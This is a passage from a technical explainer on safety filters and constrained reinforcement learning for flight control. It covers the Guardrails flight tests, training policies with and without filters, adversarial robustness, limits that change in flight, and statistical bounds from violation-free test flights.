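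The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and holding altitude keeps it clear of a floor or ceiling. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, for example, the aircraft pulls 2 g on a radius of about 2.4 km and takes 37 seconds to reverse course. From each new state, Guardrails simulates the turn and checks that the aircraft completes it without breaking any limit.

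Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup's command,

where w = e^(−βh) and β sets how early the backup begins to have an effect. If w is one half at a margin of 100 ft, it is one eighth at 300 ft. At zero margin w is 1, so the backup has full control. In the model, the aircraft therefore never leaves the set of states from which the turn is safe.

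Singletary and colleagues chose blending because it takes less computation than the smallest-change optimization. The optimization requires calculating how the result of the simulated turn changes with each of the aircraft's eight state variables, whereas blending needs only the margin. But blending also alters harmless commands, because w depends on the aircraft's state and not on the pilot's command. A pilot near the floor who starts to climb gets full control back only as the margin grows, though in the tests this happened quickly. An earlier version on a quadcopter used braking as its backup and stopped the vehicle from over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual wall.

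The flights took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, with the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Commands stayed within the limits; measured load factor exceeded them by fractions of a g |
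| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held; the aircraft oscillated mildly |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then kept rolling towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both together, about 5 degrees nose down | Both limits held until the pilot took over and ended the test |
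| Geofence, floor and load factor | Tried repeatedly to break them, in one test for ten minutes | Fence and floor held; measured load factor again exceeded its limits slightly |

The load-factor results show how a simplified model can weaken a guarantee. Guardrails enforced this limit without simulation, by clamping the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g. Clamping is enough in its model, where the aircraft never overshoots the commanded value, but the real aircraft did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest either clamping to a narrower range or treating load factor as a state limit with a more detailed actuator model. They describe the test points as a 100 per cent success, which is fair for altitude and the geofence but not for load factor, because even a small, brief rise above 4 g violates the limit.

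The oscillation occurred because w fluctuated while the pilot pushed against the floor, rapidly shifting control between the pilot's command and the backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some authority, and w stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test. They also found that the filter began to act rather far from the floor.

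Limits can conflict with each other. In one test with several limits, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid the fence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves almost nothing for climbing away from the floor. A filter that handled the fence and the floor separately could put the aircraft in a position where it could easily keep either limit but not both. Guardrails avoids this by checking all the limits along the same simulated turn.

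Its model leaves out changes in airspeed, however, and some tests produced rapid losses of speed. Singletary and colleagues propose preventing these with limits on pitch and angle of attack. The model also leaves out wind. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, an aircraft takes about 18 seconds to turn from head-on to parallel with a fence, and a 20 m/s wind would carry it some 370 m towards the fence in that time. Guardrails would detect the drift, since it starts each simulation from the measured position, but an aircraft already close to the fence might not have 370 m of room.

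No learned policy flew in these tests. A learned policy can fly the X-62A, and Guardrails would process its commands the same way as a pilot's. But a policy might behave differently near a limit. For example, it could reverse its commands much faster than a human can, and blending already produced oscillations with a human pilot. Singletary is the co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the method.

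### Filtering a controller that adapts

A filter can cause problems for a controller that adjusts itself in flight. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, simulated a drone with a conventional controller and a learned one. The conventional controller calculates control-surface deflections from the aircraft's equations. The learned part adjusts 12 estimates of the errors in those equations, and the controller uses the estimates to correct its commands. A barrier filter then limits bank and pitch to 30 degrees and limits the rates of roll, pitch and yaw.

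For the rates, the filter uses the continuous form of the barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −γh, with γ = 5 per second. At the simulation's time step of 0.02 seconds, this γ corresponds to a λ of about 0.095 in the discrete form.

Bank angle needs more care because the ailerons change the roll rate first and the bank angle only later. The filter therefore uses a margin that combines bank angle and roll rate. As a simplified example, suppose the bank limit is 30 degrees and the drone may roll towards it at no more than three times the remaining angle per second. At 20 degrees of bank it may roll at up to 30 degrees per second, but at 25 degrees only at up to 15. The combined margin serves the same purpose as subtracting the pull-up height from the altitude margin. It works only if the ailerons are powerful enough to slow the roll in time. Raguse and colleagues state that some deflection must meet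 the condition for each limit, but they do not prove that a single set of deflections can always meet all five conditions.

The filter also has to allow for errors in its model. Allowing for the largest possible error would make it very cautious, so Raguse and colleagues add a *disturbance observer*, which estimates the error from the aircraft's measured rotation. The filter then only has to allow for the error in that estimate. After a short start-up period, the estimation error is at most the model error's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the error in pitch acceleration can change by up to 10 degrees per second squared every second, and the gain is 20 per second, the filter has to allow for 0.5 degrees per second squared.

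That figure is reliable only if the model error changes no faster than assumed. Part of the error is proportional to how far the control surfaces are deflected, so a sudden elevator movement causes a sudden change in the error. The assumption therefore also limits how fast the surfaces can move.

Raguse and colleagues tested the system in one scenario with changes in course, altitude and speed. The conventional controller alone exceeded the bank limit. With the learned part and the filter added, the drone followed its commands accurately except at about 35 and 65 seconds, when they would have broken a limit and the filter kept it within bounds.

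In another simulation, Raguse and colleagues removed a feature called *pseudo control hedging*. The learned part compares the drone's motion with a reference and treats any difference as a model error. When the filter overrides a command, the drone departs from the reference for a reason unrelated to the model. Hedging adjusts the reference to include the filter's effect. Without it, the learned part adapted to counter the filter's corrections, and its estimates grew until they reached their maximum allowed values. Raguse and colleagues warn that this could make the aircraft less stable. A policy that stops learning before it flies cannot develop this problem in flight, though a filter can have similar effects during training.

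### The conditions behind the guarantee

The filters in these studies depend on different assumptions.

| Study | Model used by the filter | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastgoftar | Table of cells from a point-mass vehicle | One simulated recovery | Large cells, no uncertainty |
| Singletary and colleagues | Eight-variable aircraft model | 14 test points in flight | No wind, simplified actuators |
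| Raguse and colleagues | Rotational equations with bounded errors | One simulated scenario | Unproven when control surfaces saturate |

A filter also depends on its sensors. If an altimeter reads 10 m too high, an aircraft that the filter holds at the altitude floor is 10 m below it. A sensor failure can be worse, because the filter may command a dangerous manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that causes the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To prevent this, the system monitors the equipment it relies on and does not start a recovery if any of it has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and at very high angles of attack. These exclusions are sensible, but a guarantee that a limit always holds would have to list them.

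Longer simulations are more sensitive to errors and disturbances. A pull-up takes a few seconds, while the backup turn can take more than half a minute. Designers can shorten the simulation by calculating a larger backup set before flight, so the aircraft reaches a safe ending sooner. They can also simulate paths under a range of possible disturbances instead of a single path, which requires more computation and makes the filter intervene earlier.

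Computers also check a flight only at intervals. If a simulation records the aircraft's height once a second during a 1.5 g pull-up, the true lowest point can be 0.6 m below the lowest recorded one. An aircraft on a 10-degree descent at 100 m/s loses 1.7 m between checks a tenth of a second apart. Engineers can shorten the intervals or add a small margin, so these gaps are easier to deal with than an unknown gust or a faulty sensor.

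### What filtering costs

Every extra margin makes the filter intervene when it may not need to, and pilots have little patience with this. The designers of the F-16's system ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last partly because pilots can switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The system therefore has a setting with smaller margins for low-level flying.

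In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From their responses, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The aircraft descending at 10 degrees and 100 m/s descends 26 m in that time. The 5 m/s downdraught in the opening example needed an allowance of 23 m, which would leave only 3 m for errors in the altimeter, the model or the timing. A filter that allowed for all of these would probably intervene earlier than pilots would accept.

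Unlike an impatient pilot, a learned policy cannot switch the filter off, so designers can set wider margins in exchange for some performance. The loss is almost zero for an aircraft that cruises far from its limits, but an entry vehicle would lose performance for much of the flight because its best trajectory tends to run along its limits.

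## From training to flight

Designers can put a run-time filter into the simulator as well as the aircraft, so that the policy never breaks a limit while it learns. But the policy may break the limit as soon as someone removes the filter. Even a policy that stays within the limit without a filter in the simulator may break it in a real aircraft, which never quite matches the simulated one. The pilot may also change the limit after training.

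### Three claims about compliance

"The policy respects the limit" can mean that it caused few violations while learning, that the finished policy keeps the limit in the simulator, or that the aircraft keeps it in flight. These claims are largely independent. A policy may crash thousands of simulated aircraft before it learns to stay within the limit. Another policy, trained with a safety filter, may cause few violations during training but never learn where the limit is.

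Violations during training do direct harm only if the training uses real aircraft, and then their total is a poor guide to the danger. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths with similar totals. One has a run of eight violating steps, while the other never has more than three in a row. The paper's measure divides the longest run in each flight by the flight's length, then keeps the largest result in each batch of flights. If both paths lasted 50 steps, their ratios would be 0.16 and 0.06.

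Eckel and colleagues average the measure separately over the beginning, middle and end of training, because policies explore most at the start. They also argue that brief violations teach a policy more than long ones, since they happen near the edge of the forbidden region. On the two hardest versions of their own test task, none of the five algorithms they tried safely found the best route. The measure describes only training, so a designer must still test the finished policy.

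### What differs in the aircraft

A policy might learn in the simulator to start the opening example's 1.5 g pull-up 36 m above the floor. The pull-up uses 31 m, which leaves 5 m to spare. If the real wing produces 10 per cent less lift, the aircraft reaches only 1.35 g. The height lost is inversely proportional to n − 1, which falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so the pull-up now uses 44 m, more than 40 per cent extra, and the aircraft drops about 8 m below the floor.

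An extra delay of 0.3 seconds between the sensors and the elevator would use up the 5 m by itself. Errors in measured speed matter too. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of a 4.9 kg drone that cruises at 21 m/s and whose measured airspeed has a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Pull-up height grows with the square of speed, so a reading 2 m/s too low would make the drone underestimate that height by about 18 per cent.

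Training tends to leave little room for such errors. If flying low earns reward, the policy learns to keep only the margin that the simulator requires.

Starting states can mislead in the same way. The F-16 protection policy described earlier was trained without roll commands and later failed on two runs that included them. The choice of starting states can also distort comparisons between methods. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some gave only the safe method an easier range of starting states. When they corrected this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

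Engineers also change how the policy chooses commands when they deploy it. During training, the policy usually draws each command at random from a bell curve to explore. In flight, it normally sends the centre of the curve instead. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, did this when they moved their networks from a simulator to quadrotors.

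Switching off the noise often reduces violations, because random commands cause some of them. But it can make the aircraft fly more aggressively. Suppose the curve is centred on a nose-down command of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the actuator accepts at most 1. Clamping reduces every command above 1 to 1 and leaves weaker commands unchanged, so the average command in training is about 0.85. With the noise off, the aircraft receives 0.95 every time and descends more steeply than it did on average in training. A designer should therefore measure violations with the noise off.

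### Relying on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out how a filter affects learning. They used three tasks, none of which involved an aircraft. One was to balance a pendulum within about 57 degrees of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a small spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that decreased as it approached.

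Hamilton and colleagues compared switching filters with barrier filters. Each kind came in two versions, one that used a formula for the recoverable set and one that simulated the backup controller while running. They trained ten policies in each configuration and tested each policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

These are the results for PPO on the two-dimensional docking task, with a switching filter that used a formula.

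| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violating steps per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, its command recorded as the policy's own | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

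The policies trained with a filter and no penalty learned to dock but relied on the filter to keep them under the speed limit. Without it, they docked almost as often but were over the limit two-thirds of the time. When the filter was on, it intervened at a similar share of steps. Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent on the filter if its reward and success rate drop significantly without it, so these policies look independent by that test.

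If the policy commands too much speed and the filter slows the spacecraft down, the spacecraft still makes progress and the policy still earns its reward. A policy that slows down by itself earns no extra reward for doing so. Adding a small penalty for each filter intervention gives that policy the higher reward, and in this test it cut violations from 155 steps per episode to about one.

Removing a filter that simulated its backup also lowered success rates. On the two-dimensional task, policies trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of tests with the filter and 34 per cent without it. The penalty narrowed the gap, to 73 per cent with the filter and 46 per cent without it. On the three-dimensional task, policies trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that the random seed affected whether a policy came to depend on the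 filter, so a designer cannot assume that a second training run will behave like the first.

To teach the policy the right response, training can record the filter's command as if the policy had chosen it. This worked for SAC (soft actor-critic) on the pendulum but failed with PPO, whose updates assume that the recorded commands came from the policy's own distribution. The resulting PPO policies kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter intervening about 28 times per episode, but for only 65 steps on average without the filter.

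Hamilton and colleagues had the most consistent success when they trained without a filter and penalized violations. When training itself must be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the policy when the filter intervenes. In their experiments, switching filters produced better policies in the long run than barrier filters, probably because switching filters intervene only at the last moment, so the policy encounters more varied situations. Even the best policies in the study averaged about one violating step per episode, so a hard constraint would still require a filter after training.

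### Correcting the command outside or inside the policy

In these experiments the filter was part of the environment. It altered the policy's command, and the policy learned from the outcome without observing the change. A designer can instead build the filter into the policy as its last layer, so that training can calculate how a change in the network's output would change the corrected command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements for filters that send the nearest safe command. It proves that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both; they differ in how easily training finds it.

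Both arrangements suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, in which the filter turns many unsafe commands into the same safe one. Suppose a quadcopter's filter allows a descent of at most 2 m/s, the best speed is 1 m/s, and the policy currently commands 5 m/s. Commands of 3, 5 and 10 m/s all produce a descent of 2 m/s, so small changes to the policy don't change the reward.

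If the filter is part of the policy, training calculates the slope of min(u, 2) at u = 5, which is exactly zero, so the policy gets no signal to change. With several controls, the signal disappears only in the direction that the filter corrects. If the filter is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, has to learn from experience that the reward is flat at u = 5. Its estimate is imperfect and may slope slightly, which can keep the policy changing, though not necessarily in the right direction.

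A penalty on the size of the correction restores the signal. If the penalty is w(u − 2), it is 3w for a command of 5 m/s and w for a command of 3 m/s, so training pushes the command down until it reaches 2 m/s. The ordinary reward then lowers it to 1 m/s. A fixed penalty for each intervention would be the same at 3 and 5 m/s, so it would give training no direction until exploration happened to find a safe command. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often beat fixed ones.

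In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy, but with a suitable penalty that arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks. It takes more computation, though, and the theory doesn't cover PPO and SAC, which modify the basic method. For a pilot, keeping the filter that the policy trained with matters more than which arrangement is used. In either arrangement, the network may still output a 5 m/s command when training ends, and that command will take effect if someone removes the filter.

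Dunlap and colleagues avoided the problem by training without a filter and adding one only for the experiments. Their networks steered a simulated spacecraft around another one to inspect it, while quadrotors in a cage reproduced the motion on a smaller scale. The filter enforced limits on speed and on the distance between the two spacecraft, and a separate filter kept the quadrotors off the walls. They report that both the networks and the filter coped with real-world disturbances. This is encouraging, though a quadrotor in a cage meets milder disturbances than an aircraft in weather. Because the policy trained without the filter, it can't have learned to depend on it, but it also hasn't learned what to do when the filter overrides its commands.

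### Training against disturbances

The usual way to prepare a policy for differences between simulator and aircraft is *domain randomization*, which randomly varies the simulator's wind, delays, sensor errors and aerodynamics during training. The policy has to work across the whole range, but it learns mainly from typical combinations, and the combination that takes the aircraft below its altitude floor may be rare.

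*Adversarial training* deliberately searches for bad combinations. A second policy, the adversary, controls the disturbances and earns reward whenever the flight-control policy loses it. Training alternates between updating the two policies.

Marquis and colleagues used this method to train a fixed-wing drone to follow figure-of-eight paths. Every simulated flight included steady winds of 3 to 7 m/s, gusts, sensor noise and delays of up to 0.04 seconds. The adversary could also alter the six coefficients that determine the forces and moments on the aircraft, within ranges and rates of change taken from flight data. For comparison, they trained other policies with random alterations of the same size. They trained four policies in each setting and tested each on 1,000 flights against an adversary trained against a different controller.

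| Training | Mean path error | Largest error per flight, averaged over flights |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

After 100 rounds, adversarial training gave the worst results, probably because the policy had not yet learned to fly well enough to benefit from an opponent. After 500 rounds, it had reduced the mean error by 15 per cent and the largest error by 27 per cent. The best adversarial policies rarely strayed more than 15 m from the path, while the others sometimes strayed up to 25 m. An operator who wants to stay above a minimum altitude could therefore set the path about 10 m lower, although some flights could still stray more than 15 m.

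Marquis and colleagues then trained one policy for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a conventional controller. Against an adversary, the policy's mean error was 2.77 m and its largest error averaged 8.02 m, compared with 5.96 m and 12.12 m for the conventional controller. Its mean error was also well below that of the 500-round policies, but its largest error was higher than theirs. That increase could be an artefact, because the tests may have used different adversaries. It could also arise because the reward adds up tracking accuracy over the whole flight and does not single out the worst moment. All these results come from simulation, and Marquis and colleagues leave flight tests to future work.

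Their study had no cost or budget. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply adversarial training to constrained policies. Their attacker targets the sensors instead of the aerodynamics, adding an error to what the policy observes. The error may change only gradually from one step to the next, but the permitted change grows over time, somewhat like the error in an altimeter that drifts faster and faster. They tested simulated balls and cars that had to stay inside boundaries or below a speed limit. The table shows the average cost per episode.

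| Task | PID multiplier, accurate sensors | PID multiplier, under attack | Trained with random noise, under attack | Trained against another attacker, under attack | TCRL, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 7.8 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 4.6 | 241.5 | 140.4 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 0.2 | 2.7 | 38.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Car, run | 0.0 | 30.8 | 34.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

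On the last task, the ordinary constrained policy had no violations with accurate sensors and a cost of about 31 with corrupted ones. Training with random noise hardly helped on one task, helped somewhat on another, and made results worse on both car tasks. Real sensor errors are not chosen to do the most harm, so ordinary faults are less dangerous than these figures suggest. Still, a clean record with accurate sensors is weak evidence that a policy will stay within its limits when the sensors are wrong.

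Xu and colleagues report that their method, TCRL, reduces cost by a factor of up to about 190. That figure compares TCRL with the noise-trained policy on the last task, where TCRL's cost is only about half that of the best alternative. When a different attacker tried to maximize cost at each step, the policy trained against that attacker had a lower cost than TCRL on all four tasks. Protection therefore depends partly on which disturbances the designer anticipated.

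TCRL estimates the cost of the worst observation errors within a stated range and keeps that estimate within the budget. This is stricter than averaging over the errors, but the constraint still applies to the expected total cost over a flight. The published formulas are also inconsistent. The definition of the worst-case cost takes a maximum over the commands that an attacker could provoke, while the training target takes a minimum, which would make the estimate too low, though the software may correctly use the maximum.

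### Budgets and limits that change after training

A pilot may tighten a limit because of weather, traffic or a passenger who feels unwell. A policy trained for one budget has no input for changing it. The simplest remedy is to make the budget an input and train with several values. A policy trained with Sauté RL already takes its remaining budget as an input, so it can in principle start a flight with a different budget.

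Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out to cover many budgets after collecting experience at only a few. Their method, CCPO, has two parts. One estimates future reward and cost as

Q(s, a | d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d),

where ψ describes the situation and the command, and z describes the budget. Because z depends on nothing but the budget, the method can learn how it varies from a few examples and fill in the values between them.

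The other part uses these estimates to work out how the policy should behave under each budget. It raises the probability of each command in proportion to

exp( (Q_reward − λ Q_cost) / η ),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for that budget and η limits how far the policy moves in one update. The method solves for both numbers separately at each budget. A single network then learns to imitate the results for all of them.

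Yao and colleagues collected experience at budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and tested the policy at 13 budgets from 10 to 70. They compared it with policies that received the budget as an extra input, and with blends of policies each trained for a single budget. For a budget of 30, a blend averages the commands of the policies for 20 and 40. For a budget of 10, it takes 1.5 times the command of the policy for 20 and subtracts half the command of the policy for 40. The table gives the average cost in excess of the budget at the ten budgets not used in training.

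| Task | CCPO | Budget as an extra input (SAC) | Blended policies (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Car, circle | 1.5 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Drone, circle | 0.5 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| Drone, run | 0.3 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 3.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

CCPO came closest to the budget on every task except the last, where blending was safer but earned slightly less reward. Blending failed on the drone's run task, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the drone's strongly nonlinear response. Blending safe commands can produce an unsafe one, as with the averaged turns around a tower.

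The method still limits cost only on average, because it requires the expected cost to stay within d for each d in the range. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the expected cost can exceed an unseen budget, assuming that the Q formula above holds and that z is close to a polynomial. A hard limit needs a budget of zero, which is outside the range they tested.

A more basic problem is that raising an altitude floor changes what counts as a violation, and CCPO only lets the user adjust how much violation to tolerate. Cost estimates for a floor of 3,000 ft do not apply to a floor of 5,000 ft, whatever the budget. One remedy is to give the policy the aircraft's height above the floor as an input and train it with floors at many altitudes.

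In a filter that uses a formula or an in-flight simulation, the floor is a number that the software subtracts from the altitude. The pilot can raise it from 3,000 ft to 4,000 ft, and the same proof still holds as long as the aircraft is in the recoverable set for the new floor. With a filter built from tables, the designer may have to prune the cells again for each new limit.

The policy may still be tuned to the old floor. If it learned to cruise at 3,200 ft, it will keep commanding a descent, and the filter will spend the whole flight holding the aircraft just above 4,000 ft. This is safe if the filter's assumptions hold, but it is a poor way to fly and risks the oscillations that pilots produced by pushing against Guardrails' floor. It is better to change both together, so that the filter enforces the new floor and the policy adjusts its cruising altitude accordingly.

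### When the aircraft is already below the new floor

Suppose the aircraft is flying level at 4,000 ft and the pilot raises the floor to 5,000 ft. The aircraft is immediately 1,000 ft below its limit, whatever the controller does. If the aircraft can climb at 1,500 ft per minute, it needs at least 40 seconds to comply.

Filters designed to keep an aircraft inside its limits may respond badly to this. Every command fails a switching filter's check, so the filter starts the backup. If the backup is a level turn, as in Guardrails, the aircraft could circle at 4,000 ft indefinitely. A barrier filter with λ = 0.1 requires the aircraft to make up a tenth of the shortfall at each step, or 100 ft in a tenth of a second, which is impossible.

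The designer could reduce λ to 0.0025. The condition then requires a climb of 2.5 ft in the first step, a rate of 1,500 ft per minute, which is the most the aircraft can manage. But the required climb shrinks along with the shortfall. An aircraft that climbed only as fast as required would take about three minutes to come within 10 ft of the new floor and would never reach it.

A temporary floor avoids both problems. It could rise from 4,000 ft to 5,000 ft over one minute, which leaves some climb performance in reserve. The aircraft is never below the temporary floor, so the filter's proof applies throughout. If the aircraft were descending when the pilot made the change, the temporary floor would have to start lower. For the 10-degree descent in the opening example, it would have to start at least 31 m (about 100 ft) below the aircraft, plus an allowance for delay. The rate of rise should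 depend on the aircraft's climb performance at that moment, since a heavy aircraft or one with a failed engine may be unable to reach 5,000 ft.

The temporary floor also gives the controller a requirement that it can meet. Without it, a minute below 5,000 ft would count as 600 violating steps at ten steps a second, even though the controller had made no error. The aircraft should be required to stay above the temporary floor during the change and above 5,000 ft afterwards.

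The pilot needs to see both the requested floor and the floor the filter is enforcing. A display that shows only "floor 5,000 ft" while the filter enforces 4,200 ft could lead the pilot to assume terrain clearance that the aircraft does not yet have. If the pilot raised the floor because of a ridge 2 km ahead, an aircraft flying at 100 m/s reaches the ridge in 20 seconds, having climbed at most 500 ft. It should turn away, but nothing in the 5,000 ft limit would make the filter command a turn. Before accepting the new floor, the software should therefore at least report how long the climb will take.

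### Conflicting limits and emergency landings

Some conflicts between limits are obvious, such as a floor of 5,000 ft with a ceiling of 4,500 ft, and the software can refuse the combination. Others depend on what the aircraft is doing. For example, an aircraft 40 m above its floor, descending at 10 degrees and 200 m/s with a load-factor limit of 4 g, needs 21 m to level off. If the pilot lowers the limit to 2 g, the aircraft needs 62 m, so it can no longer keep both limits and has left the recoverable set.

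In this case the software can keep the old load-factor limit until the aircraft is level and tell the pilot that the change is pending. In general, it should apply a proposed change only after checking that the aircraft can meet all the limits together.

Waiting does not help when the conflict comes from a failure. An aircraft that has lost its only engine will descend below any minimum altitude, and it may be unable to reach a runway without crossing a geofence. The controller needs a rule for which limits to give up. One answer is a *graded specification*, a list of complete sets of requirements, ordered from the operator's first choice to the minimum acceptable. The controller follows the highest grade it can still achieve. For an emergency landing, the list might look like this.

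| Grade | Where to land | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home runway | Geofence, speed, load factor, gentle touchdown |
| B | Any runway | Speed, load factor, gentle touchdown |
| C | Open ground away from people | Speed, load factor, survivable touchdown |
| D | Anywhere away from people | Controlled flight for as long as possible |

Suppose the engine fails 900 m above the ground. The aircraft glides at 30 m/s and travels 10 m forward for each metre it descends, so in still air it can reach 9 km. Its home runway is 12 km away, another runway is 8 km away beyond the geofence, and an open field is 3 km away. The aircraft cannot achieve grade A, so it crosses the geofence and heads for the other runway under grade B. In a 5 m/s headwind, the five-minute glide would cover only 7.5 km, and the aircraft should choose the field instead.

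The wind may also pick up after the aircraft has set off for the runway. If the controller detects this too late, the aircraft may reach neither the runway nor the field. The controller should therefore keep checking that the next grade down, here landing in the field, is still achievable, and switch to it before it no longer is. The field landing then has the same role as the backup manoeuvre in a switching filter.

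A sum of penalties would instead allow a trade-off between endangering people and spending time outside the geofence. If endangering a person carries a penalty of 1,000 and each step outside the geofence carries a penalty of 1, then at ten steps a second, 100 seconds outside the geofence add up to the same penalty as endangering a person. A graded specification rules out this trade-off because every grade requires the aircraft to keep away from people if it can.

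The drawback is that someone has to decide the order before the flight, including hard cases such as choosing between a runway that the aircraft will probably reach and a field that it will certainly reach. The pilot also has to know which grade is in force, because a pilot who believes that the geofence still applies might turn back towards a home runway that the aircraft can no longer reach.

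## Showing that a limit holds on every flight

Engineers can test whether an aircraft always stays within a limit, or they can try to prove that it does. Test flights without a violation put an upper bound on the violation rate, but the bound falls slowly as flights are added and never reaches zero. A proof can rule out violations, but only for the aircraft model it uses. Both approaches are difficult when the policy is a large neural network, which is the main reason to base the safety claim on a run-time filter instead.

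### What clean flights can show

Suppose a policy completes n test flights without a violation. If each flight has the same chance p of a violation, independently of the others, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can rule out any p that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

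| Flights without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

(The first two rows use the exact equation because the approximation is poor for small n.) Rastgoftar's shielded hypersonic vehicle made one simulated recovery, and Guardrails flew 14 test points. Those tests were useful for other reasons, but there were so few that they could hardly rule out frequent violations.

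A policy that breaks its limit on one flight in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 flights. Over about 3,000 flights, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

One violation in n flights raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. If the engineers respond by retraining the policy, the old flights don't count towards the new policy's bound. Choosing the policy with the best test record from many candidates is also misleading. Suppose 20 saved policies each violate the limit on 0.3 per cent of flights, and each flies 1,000 tests. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will have no violations, although it is no safer than the rest.

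The bound applies to the mixture of conditions in the tests. If only 20 of 1,000 flights without a violation met severe turbulence, the bound for severe turbulence is 14 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the full mixture. Counting time steps instead of flights does not make up for a shortage of flights, because neighbouring steps are far from independent. Ten one-hour flights without a violation contain 360,000 steps at ten steps a second, but the violation rate could still be up to 26 per cent per flight.

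### Simulated flights and searching for failures

Simulation makes it practical to test large numbers of flights. If each flight lasts ten minutes, 300,000 flights take 50,000 hours, which a simulator running 1,000 aircraft at once in real time would finish in 50 hours. But the resulting bound applies only to the violation rate in the simulator. Suppose one real flight in 10,000 meets a downdraught that the simulator leaves out, and the downdraught always pushes the aircraft below its altitude floor. The real violation rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, however many simulated flights finish without a violation.

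Simulating more flights reduces sampling error but doesn't correct errors in the model. Engineers have to check the model separately by comparing its predictions with data from real flights, especially near the limits. This is hard because most flight data comes from ordinary flying, well away from the limits.

Random simulation also spends nearly all its time on easy flights. A search program can instead look for the gusts, delays and sensor errors that bring the aircraft closest to its floor, much as the adversary does in adversarial training. If it finds a failure, engineers can examine the specific sequence of events that led to it and fix the problem. Finding no failures is some reassurance, but it doesn't put a bound on the violation rate, because the search may have missed a failure or may not have been allowed to vary the relevant conditions.

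*Importance sampling* estimates the rate of violations from deliberately difficult flights. Suppose a dangerous gust occurs on one flight in 100,000. The tester puts it into every one of 1,000 simulated flights, and the policy breaks its limit on 200 of them. The gust therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.00001, or two violations per million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about five million flights to produce ten such violations. Importance sampling needs far fewer, but its estimate depends directly on the assumed frequency of the gust.

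### Safety targets for aircraft systems

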